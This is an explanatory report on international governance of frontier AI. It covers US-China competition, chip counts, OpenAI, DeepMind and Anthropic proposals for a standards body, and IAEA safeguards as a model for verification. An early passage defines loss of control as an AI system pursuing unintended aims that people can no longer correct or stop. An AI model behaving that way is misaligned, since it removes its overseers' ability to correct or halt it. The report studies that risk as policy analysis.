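# International governance of advanced AI: a global body that includes China, and the stages toward an agreement

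## Why advanced AI is treated as an international problem

The international governance of AI is the attempt by states to agree on common rules for building and using artificial intelligence, and on institutions to uphold them. Efforts to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, are recent, and most of the rules and institutions do not exist yet. Some proposals also cover superintelligence, meaning future AI that would far exceed people at all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable a system a state or company may build. There are declarations, rounds of talks, a new organisation in Shanghai and many proposals, several of which would put the United States and China under the same rules.

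### Why one country's rules fall short

Governments regulate most technologies alone, but this approach works poorly for frontier AI. A state can ban a drug or ground an aircraft without asking its neighbours, and its own citizens get most of the benefit. Frontier AI could harm people in countries that had no part in building it, and a government that restrains its own developers may let foreign developers take the lead.

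That fear produces a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes this problem among companies as well as states. It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him. By its rough estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

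How hard it is for states to agree on restraint depends on which outcome each prefers. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race or hold back, and both consider holding back alone the worst outcome. If both most prefer joint restraint, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. The obstacle is doubt about the other side, and a state that could see its rival holding back would do the same. But if each would most like to race while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A state then gains by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so it will hold back only if racing brings some penalty, which could be just the prospect that the rival will start racing again.

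Much of the political argument is about which of these games the great powers are playing. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), which is how a player in the prisoner's dilemma sees it. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly cause human extinction, including the deaths of its makers, in which case a country would gain little by continuing alone. Many people hold some of each view. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also urged the United States to slow China down, partly by keeping US limits on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining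 of "fearmongering".

Some of the risks that cross borders are better understood than others. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it, is the most serious and the most disputed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower or gave no estimate.

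Misuse by third parties is easier to picture. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced in July 2026 that it would publish its Kimi K3 model as open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run or alter it. Nobody can recall a model after that, and a safety law in one country does not bind a user in another. Both powers already worry about this. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, singled out Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT in September when he warned that AI makes software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons. American and British officials had tested Kimi K3 for much the same ability in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

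Advanced AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war, even without an accident or criminal misuse. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back after an attack. An AI system that could locate hidden missile submarines or disable the networks that carry launch orders would undermine that expectation, and a state that saw its rival close to having such a system might be tempted to strike first. Domestic regulators cannot remove this risk, because the decision to strike would be made by another country's government.

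### Who holds frontier AI

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes that the main competitors at the frontier are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms can build competitive models, some of them unlikely. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul is writing about competition, but the difference also matters for an international agreement, because Beijing would have to hold many more companies to its terms than Washington would.

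How far China trails the United States in AI depends on whether the gap is measured in months or in test scores. On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In spring 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the gap in test scores between the top models as having "closed almost completely". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives two figures that plainly measure different things: Stanford's 2.7% for March, and a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3% for the autumn, down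 from 15% earlier in the year.

The gap between AI models can be measured by score or by time, and both measures can be right. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, so the 6% gap in score amounted to more than seven months. Months are the more useful unit for designing an agreement, because they show how long the leader could pause before losing its lead.

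The Chinese model Kimi K3 briefly seemed to close the gap with American AI. The testing platform Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026, and an Axios article from that week was titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Even in July, UK AISI and CAISI had found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Autumn estimates of China's lag range from the two to three months that Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, gave China Daily to the possible nine months in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Around half a year seems a fair guess, and probably more on the hardest work. CAISI's private tests put DeepSeek's model lower than the company's own report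 did, and Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, concedes weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

### Compute, and why people count chips

Compute is the computing power that AI needs, and specialised chips supply most of it. They are used first to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up until it performs well, and then to run it, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes far less compute than training, but inference continues for as long as the model has users.

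A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers state the size of a training run as its total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. The time on a single chip would be

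4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 10¹⁰ seconds,

or some 317 years. Two thousand chips would need about two months. For Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI has a much shakier estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that would occupy 100,000 such chips for nearly five months.

The training threshold, a total of FLOP above which a run must be reported, approved or banned, is based on this kind of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained at a given total becomes more capable from one year to the next. This weakens a fixed threshold, which allows increasingly capable models as methods improve.

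AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million in its 2026 report. That total will have risen quickly since, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

The United States and China are much further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest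 data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad, so the 10% understates what they can use. Still, seven times the compute has given the United States a lead of only some months in model quality. Chip counts are therefore a better guide to what a country could attempt than to how good its models are.

Proposals rely on chips because the other inputs are much harder to count. Algorithms are ideas, and anyone can copy data or a trained model as a file. A chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and frontier training takes thousands of them, housed in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all leading chips. Epoch AI can estimate sales from earnings reports and company disclosures, and it tracks sites such as Huawei's with satellite images. The counts are still uncertain. Epoch's estimate of the chips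 smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

### What the legal forms oblige

States can put an arrangement on AI into several legal forms, and the names are a poor guide to how much each one asks.

| Form | What a state takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A public statement of shared aims, with no legal duty | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States, China and others acknowledged risks from frontier AI |
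| Dialogue | Attendance, and whatever political promises come out of it | The arms talks between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War |
| Standards body | A share in writing technical standards, which members may then adopt or ignore | The International Organization for Standardization |
| Treaty organisation | The duties in its founding treaty, often little more than dues and procedure | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
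| Binding limits | A legal duty not to do, build or hold certain things | New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons |

Forms of international cooperation overlap. A dialogue can produce confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, which lower mistrust without limiting what a state may do. A voluntary standard gains legal force when a government writes it into law, and the World Trade Organization's rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency does not open a country's reactors to inspection without a separate agreement.

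A "binding" agreement also constrains countries less than the word suggests. A treaty creates a duty under international law, but no world police force can make a great power comply, and most arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Presidents often use agreements that don't require this vote instead, but a successor can usually drop those more easily.

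### Four questions

It is more informative to ask who belongs to an arrangement, what it limits, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. New START, for example, was a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, so it did not cover China's arsenal. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which left no room for interpretation once the parties had agreed how to count them. The two states checked each other's compliance with satellites and up to 18 inspections a year, without an international agency. If one side breached the treaty, the other could raise a complaint in a commission or withdraw. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States withheld its own data in response.

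## OpenAI's proposal for a US-led body with China as a member

OpenAI called several times in 2026 for an international body to set safety standards for frontier AI, but it has not published a charter for one. Its main statements are a speech, a press briefing, a newspaper article and a policy post, and they differ on how much the body would do and who would belong to it. The version that made headlines, in which the United States would lead and China would be a member, comes from the briefing.

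### Four statements in seven months

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of an international body at an AI summit in Delhi on February 19. Most of the speech was about spreading AI's benefits and power widely, and he warned that centralising the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin". The body appears only in part of one sentence near the end of the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). Altman said he expected the world may need "something like the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, and wanted it to respond quickly to changing circumstances. He did not say who would lead it or mention China. He had been blunter about rivals in July 2024, when Axios (2024) reported his call for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one.

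On May 13, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, raised the possibility of including China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reporter at a briefing in Washington asked him about the summit, and he replied that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance mechanism and "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". He compared the idea to the IAEA, to which China belongs. Lehane was answering a question and said only that China could potentially participate, so his remark committed OpenAI to very little. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

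Five weeks later, Altman, Lehane and executives from rival companies met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Lehane on a forum where "the different democratic countries" could work on standards together. That wording appears to leave out China, which the earlier proposal included.

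Altman's article in the Financial Times on July 1 gave the fullest description of the body's work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to the countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman also wanted it to restrain AI companies by guarding against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Any country that follows the rules, including China, could presumably qualify. Altman's use of the IAEA as a model also suggests this, since that agency was founded while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

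The last statement, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, came out on September 21, two days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. It called on the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the countries whose AI safety institutes this work would build on: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. China is not among them, although it has had a counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since early 2025. However, OpenAI said the standards should not favour particular countries.

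Lehane's audience probably explains some of this shift. He mentioned China when a reporter asked about a summit in Beijing, and he spoke of democracies just after having lunch with the leaders of several. But the shift matters to anyone who treats "the OpenAI proposal" as a plan for bringing China in. OpenAI has said that it would support a body that includes China, though the arrangement it has described in most detail starts with ten other countries.

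### How the institutes would fit together

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. The American one, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In May Lehane suggested linking CAISI with the institutes abroad as one way to create the global body. The September text kept this design and made CAISI the hub, together with national industry associations.

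One attraction of the proposal is that work could start quickly, because governments would not first have to negotiate a treaty or hire inspectors. The institutes also already work together at times, as the British and American ones did when they tested Kimi K3. OpenAI had also spent the year promoting CAISI in the United States. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety.

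The September proposal covers three subjects. The first is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors. If institutes in Tokyo and London each reported how much research a company's AI was doing on its own, their figures would be hard to compare unless they had used the same method. The second is human oversight, including which automated research should trigger immediate human review. The third is incidents, which institutes would classify by common levels of severity, much as nuclear agencies rate accidents on a shared seven-level scale. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, that the company wanted international standards for incidents both in testing and in the real world.

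None of this would be binding. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. In the terms of the last section, the proposed body is a standards body. It has a narrower role than the forum in Altman's July article, which was supposed to govern the companies and distribute access.

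At the G7 lunch, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, according to an OpenAI official. The board resembles the September version more closely than the IAEA does. The G20 countries set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and China has been a member from the start. Its members work by consensus, and its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

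### How Hassabis and Amodei would do it

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their own plans within the same few weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) stresses the similarities among all three plans, which include outside testing before release, a focus on the few most powerful models, and American leadership of a body with international reach. The plans differ more on how other countries would take part.

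| | Altman | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The IAEA, with aviation and financial standards | FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator | The US Federal Aviation Administration |
| Who belongs | Governments, companies and experts | Frontier developers, at first without other states | No members, since it is a US agency |
| Washington's role | Leads the forum | Sets up and oversees the body | Can block or withdraw a model |
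| Penalty | Loss of access to the technology | In time, exclusion from the US market | A ban on release |
| China | Possible member in May, not a listed partner in September | Not mentioned, but foreign models could be covered | Separate agreements, from narrow to ambitious |

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by the industry. A comparable body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokers under a federal agency's oversight. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that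 he hoped to have it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body of this kind, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

Hassabis's essay does not mention China, but the plan could still reach Chinese companies. The tests could apply to any frontier model, open or closed, from any country. A Beijing developer that wanted American customers would then have to satisfy an American body in which its government had no seat. That might work on a company selling a service, but it would work less well on an open-weight model. A rule that stopped American cloud companies from hosting the model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded or affect its use elsewhere.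 Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point from which other countries might reach a consensus, but does not specify how they would reach it.

Of the three plans, Amodei's, dated June 10, is the strictest within the United States. As The Decoder describes it, qualified outsiders would have to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. Anthropic addressed the plan mainly to the federal government.

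In his September essay, Amodei proposed starting with coordination among democracies and then seeking agreements with "authoritarian governments" at several levels of difficulty, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports in order. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to Cold War caps on missiles that left each side its deterrent. Under this plan, China would negotiate as a separate party and start as an equal of the United States. Lehane's May version would instead have made China a member of a US-led organisation, without that equal standing.

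### What the plans leave open

Neither Hassabis's essay nor the press accounts of the other two plans include a voting rule for states. The rule would matter when the body had to decide a contested question, such as whether a country had broken the standards. One vote per state would let a majority overrule the United States. Weighting votes by computing power would give the United States control, and requiring consensus would let any member block a finding against itself. "US-led" could describe a body with any of these rules, or could mean only that an American chairs it.

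The proposal is just as vague about inspection. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while developers train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can observe very little. CAISI can test a finished model if the developer hands it over, but that does not reveal whether the developer is training another one it has not declared. Amodei and Altman have both promised outside evaluators ongoing access to their companies, with offices and laptops, but those commitments cover only two American firms.

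Hassabis is the most specific about funding. He proposes that the industry pay most of the cost and that independent members hold a majority on the board. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already oversees FINRA, would oversee the new body. That arrangement seems unlikely to carry over to a global organisation, because Beijing would have little reason to accept test results from a body that American companies pay for and an American agency supervises.

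Enforcement drew the most attention at the time. On the day of Altman's article, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which urged governments to accept the companies' offer but give government and civil society seats in the process and make the results enforceable. The September text instead moved toward voluntary standards, which reduce the need for votes and inspectors only because a country that ignored them would not be breaking any rules.

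### Access in return for compliance

The July article includes one incentive to comply. Countries and companies that follow the rules get the technology, and others presumably do not. Axios describes this as using access to frontier models and markets "as leverage for compliance". The arrangement resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept checks in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

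How much leverage this gives depends on how much better the best American model is than what a country could use instead. China could use its own models, which are about half a year behind on the estimates in the previous section. Most other countries have an alternative that is not much worse, since they can download Chinese open-weight models and run them if they have the chips. China's published models therefore limit what the United States can demand from any country in return for access. Lehane (2026) makes a similar observation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post for OpenAI on September 9. He expects that models developed around the world, including open ones, "will increasingly approach today's frontier". If so, the capabilities that access offers today will be freely available before long, and a country that dislikes the rules can wait for them.

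Half a year matters a lot in some fields, however. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which people can use the newest models to repair critical systems before attackers have anything as good. A government that gets the model early can look for vulnerabilities in its power grid before attackers do. Beijing could benefit from this too, given its state security minister's warning about Claude and GPT. But a model that can find flaws in a country's own systems can also find them in other countries' systems, so Washington would be most reluctant to give China this kind of access.

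American companies have another reason to hesitate over widening access to their models. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic complain that Chinese developers already use the outputs of leading American models to build rival systems far more cheaply. If that is right, Chinese firms get part of the benefit of access without complying with any rules, and wider access would help them copy more.

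Chips would be a better incentive for China than models. China is much shorter of computing power than of good models, so relaxing export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips abroad, would change what Chinese developers could attempt far more than a subscription to an American model would. Altman reportedly offered "the technology", and the surrounding discussion is about models. If the offer did include chips, the United States would be giving China the resource its own lead depends on in exchange for compliance, and Amodei is among those who want to keep the controls in place.

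The United States also might not keep its side of the agreement. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Users in allied countries lost access too, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating a release with no established procedure to follow. At the G7 lunch five days after the order, Lehane said that standards might help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". A Canadian or German minister would probably have taken this as protection against another suspension.

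The bargain makes some sense for such countries, because they have no frontier developer of comparable strength and rules would be better than depending on unpredictable decisions by the Commerce Department. But it would not help them much unless the US promised not to cut off members that complied, and neither Altman's article, as reported, nor Hassabis's essay contains that promise. A Brookings analyst argued that the order had undercut the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI, and urged it to work with G7 partners and the safety institutes instead of "blindsiding allies".

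The incentive is therefore strongest for countries that are unlikely to build dangerous systems themselves, and weakest for China, which is more able to build them than any other country outside the United States. Losing access to American models would hurt Kenya, for example, but would not stop a training run in Inner Mongolia. The bargain is a reasonable enough way to build a club of democracies around American models, but it gives China little reason to join.

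### Whether China would enter

China might still join for other reasons, such as helping to write the rules or getting some assurance about what American developers are doing. It has joined many organisations that other countries founded, including the IAEA and the World Trade Organization, but their formal rules do not name the United States as leader.

The trouble with the institute network is that its hub, CAISI, sits in the same department that administers controls on chip sales to China and that cut off foreign users in June. CAISI has also published assessments that put Chinese models well behind American ones. Even if those assessments are accurate, Chinese officials would have an obvious objection to letting this office coordinate the standards by which the world judges their companies. On the day of the September proposal, Gizmodo asked in a headline whether Beijing would be content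 for the United States to define global standards. ChinaTechNews reposted the article as *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

China also has alternatives to joining a US-led body. Brookings concluded from the summer's AI meetings that China wants to build its own institutional structure. China already has a direct channel to Washington. On the weekend before OpenAI's September post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such a dialogue would give China much of what it might want from OpenAI's incident standards, and on equal terms.

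Some Americans doubt that China would accept any limits. In August David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. He argued that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). His objection is to rules that bind only Americans, so it applies more strongly to Amodei's agency than to a body that includes China. But if he is right that China will not accept the same constraints, it will never join such a body.

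A body that China might join would probably need a neutral secretariat and a Chinese share in writing the tests. The United States could still lead by calling the first meeting. It is unclear whether an American administration would agree to such a body, and OpenAI has not asked for that agreement in anything it has published since May.

### The charge of self-interest

Even before the Lehane briefing, critics accused OpenAI of talking about large future arrangements to avoid smaller rules now. In April OpenAI published a paper of economic and social proposals for the age of superintelligence, and Goldman (2026) collected reactions to it in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the ideas were so politically difficult that the paper amounted to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, a former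 head of AI policy at a UN technology office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, but said this was no reason to dismiss the document. An international body would be even harder to achieve politically than most of what was in that paper, so the same suspicion easily applies to it.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the chief sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's safety law, SB 53, while legislators were still debating it. If a company fights state laws while praising international rules that dozens of governments would have to negotiate, the obvious reading is that it prefers the slower option.

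OpenAI replies that domestic rules come first. In a July post, Lehane proposed starting with state laws, then moving to a national standard and then a US-led global framework. In September he wrote that the United States "needs to establish credible standards at home" if it is to lead abroad. In the September post he asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements before it adjourns and endorses four more California bills, admitting that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them. He also writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is hard to reconcile with Calvin's account of what the company did, and how its president's money was used, while politicians were fighting over those laws.

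Since September, OpenAI has been asking for both domestic and global rules, so it is hard to argue that it offers global rules in place of domestic ones. But its requests are fairly mild. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of the June blueprint, notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's deployment, whereas Amodei's agency could. The international standards, as OpenAI describes them, would not require anyone's approval either. A company that expected to be far ahead could easily accept both sets of rules.

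A related worry is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make an industry safer end up protecting its largest firms. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, while start-ups do not. Lehane and Hassabis both answer that the rules would cover only frontier models, which would spare most small companies. But a small company that caught up would face the full process just as it began to threaten the firms that had helped to write it. In an international body, these newcomers would include Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek's successors, as well as American start-ups with better methods.

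## The nuclear agency as a model: what carries over to AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman and Lehane both invoked as a model, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It is based in Vienna and has about 180 member states. Its Statute needed ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. It took effect in July 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing hydrogen bombs.

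### How the agency works

Under the Statute, the agency must spread nuclear energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The drafters expected members to hand over nuclear material, which the agency would store and supply to projects it had approved. Inspectors have a right of access "at all times", but only to projects that the agency assists and arrangements that states ask it to check.

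A 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. The outgoing board picks the ten member countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country from any region not represented among those ten, and the full membership elects 22 more. Each governor has one vote, nobody has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority. An AI agency with these rules would guarantee seats for the United States and China, but neither could block a finding against itself without other members' votes.

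If inspectors find a breach, the board tells the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency itself can only cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's rights. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

The ban on building bombs comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises its bargain: states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept the agency's checks, while the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. The treaty also restricts members' exports of nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Supplier states,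 rather than the agency, apply these export controls, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, having earlier denounced it as discriminatory. The treaty recognises as a nuclear power any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so China could join and keep its arsenal. China's agreement with the agency, in force since 1989, covers only civilian facilities that China offers for inspection. The United States belongs to both the agency and the treaty on the same terms.

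For most other states, the agency applies safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Each state declares its nuclear facilities, with a few exceptions such as mines. Operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and the state reports them to the agency. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation and may measure again or request a special inspection. It can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot confirm compliance, even without proof of a weapons programme, but in practice it waits for fairly clear evidence.

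Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they sample. Suppose a plant holds 1,000 containers and the operator has taken a little material from 50 of them. The chance that *n* containers picked at random are all intact is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 10% when *n* is 45. Checking 45 containers gives a 90% chance of catching the theft, which is the agency's standard for its most sensitive material. The same sample would probably miss a single emptied container, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks of many more. The same arithmetic would apply to racks of chips. Verification is also cheap. The agency's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, the price of some 5,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

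### What makes a quantity worth inspecting

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates the conversion time, how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb components. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

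| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

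The detection goals set how often inspectors visit, but they only roughly match the conversion times. A state with plutonium metal in store and everything else prepared could finish the components before the next monthly check. The agency may inspect less often in states where it has concluded that no material is hidden.

These figures depend on money as well as physics. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of 8. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. It is already short of funds, so any proposal to change the number becomes a political dispute among its members. According to Baker, some critics think that as little as an eighth of the official quantities could be enough for a weapon. Physics still limits how low the figures can go, because a chain reaction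 needs a certain mass of material. The agency's figures for uranium have not changed since its first glossary in 1980.

### What safeguards missed

No state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT, although seven pursued them, by the count Baker uses. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the treaty's standard safeguards. States that cheated mostly did so at undeclared sites.

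Iraq came closest. Before the 1991 Gulf War it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting, and the outside world learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the war. The standard agreements, which date from the early 1970s, gave inspectors very little power to look for hidden sites. According to Baker, this was probably because negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites, that few states could build a complete fuel cycle in secret, and that governments would never accept inspectors roaming their territory.

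The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories, and let inspectors visit almost any suspected location at a day's notice. Each state must accept it separately, and many have not. Even with these powers, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services, and proving that nothing is hidden takes a long time. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force were hiding anything. An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres would start with the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

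North Korea is a different kind of failure, because the accounting worked. In 1992 the agency's first inspections showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Years of negotiation followed, and a 1994 deal froze the country's reactors. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had suspended an earlier notice in 1993 with one day left. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

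In arms control, "breakout" means that a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. A state that left an AI agreement would keep its data centres, as North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium. If it already had a dangerous model in storage, it could start using the model at once.

### Uranium and chips

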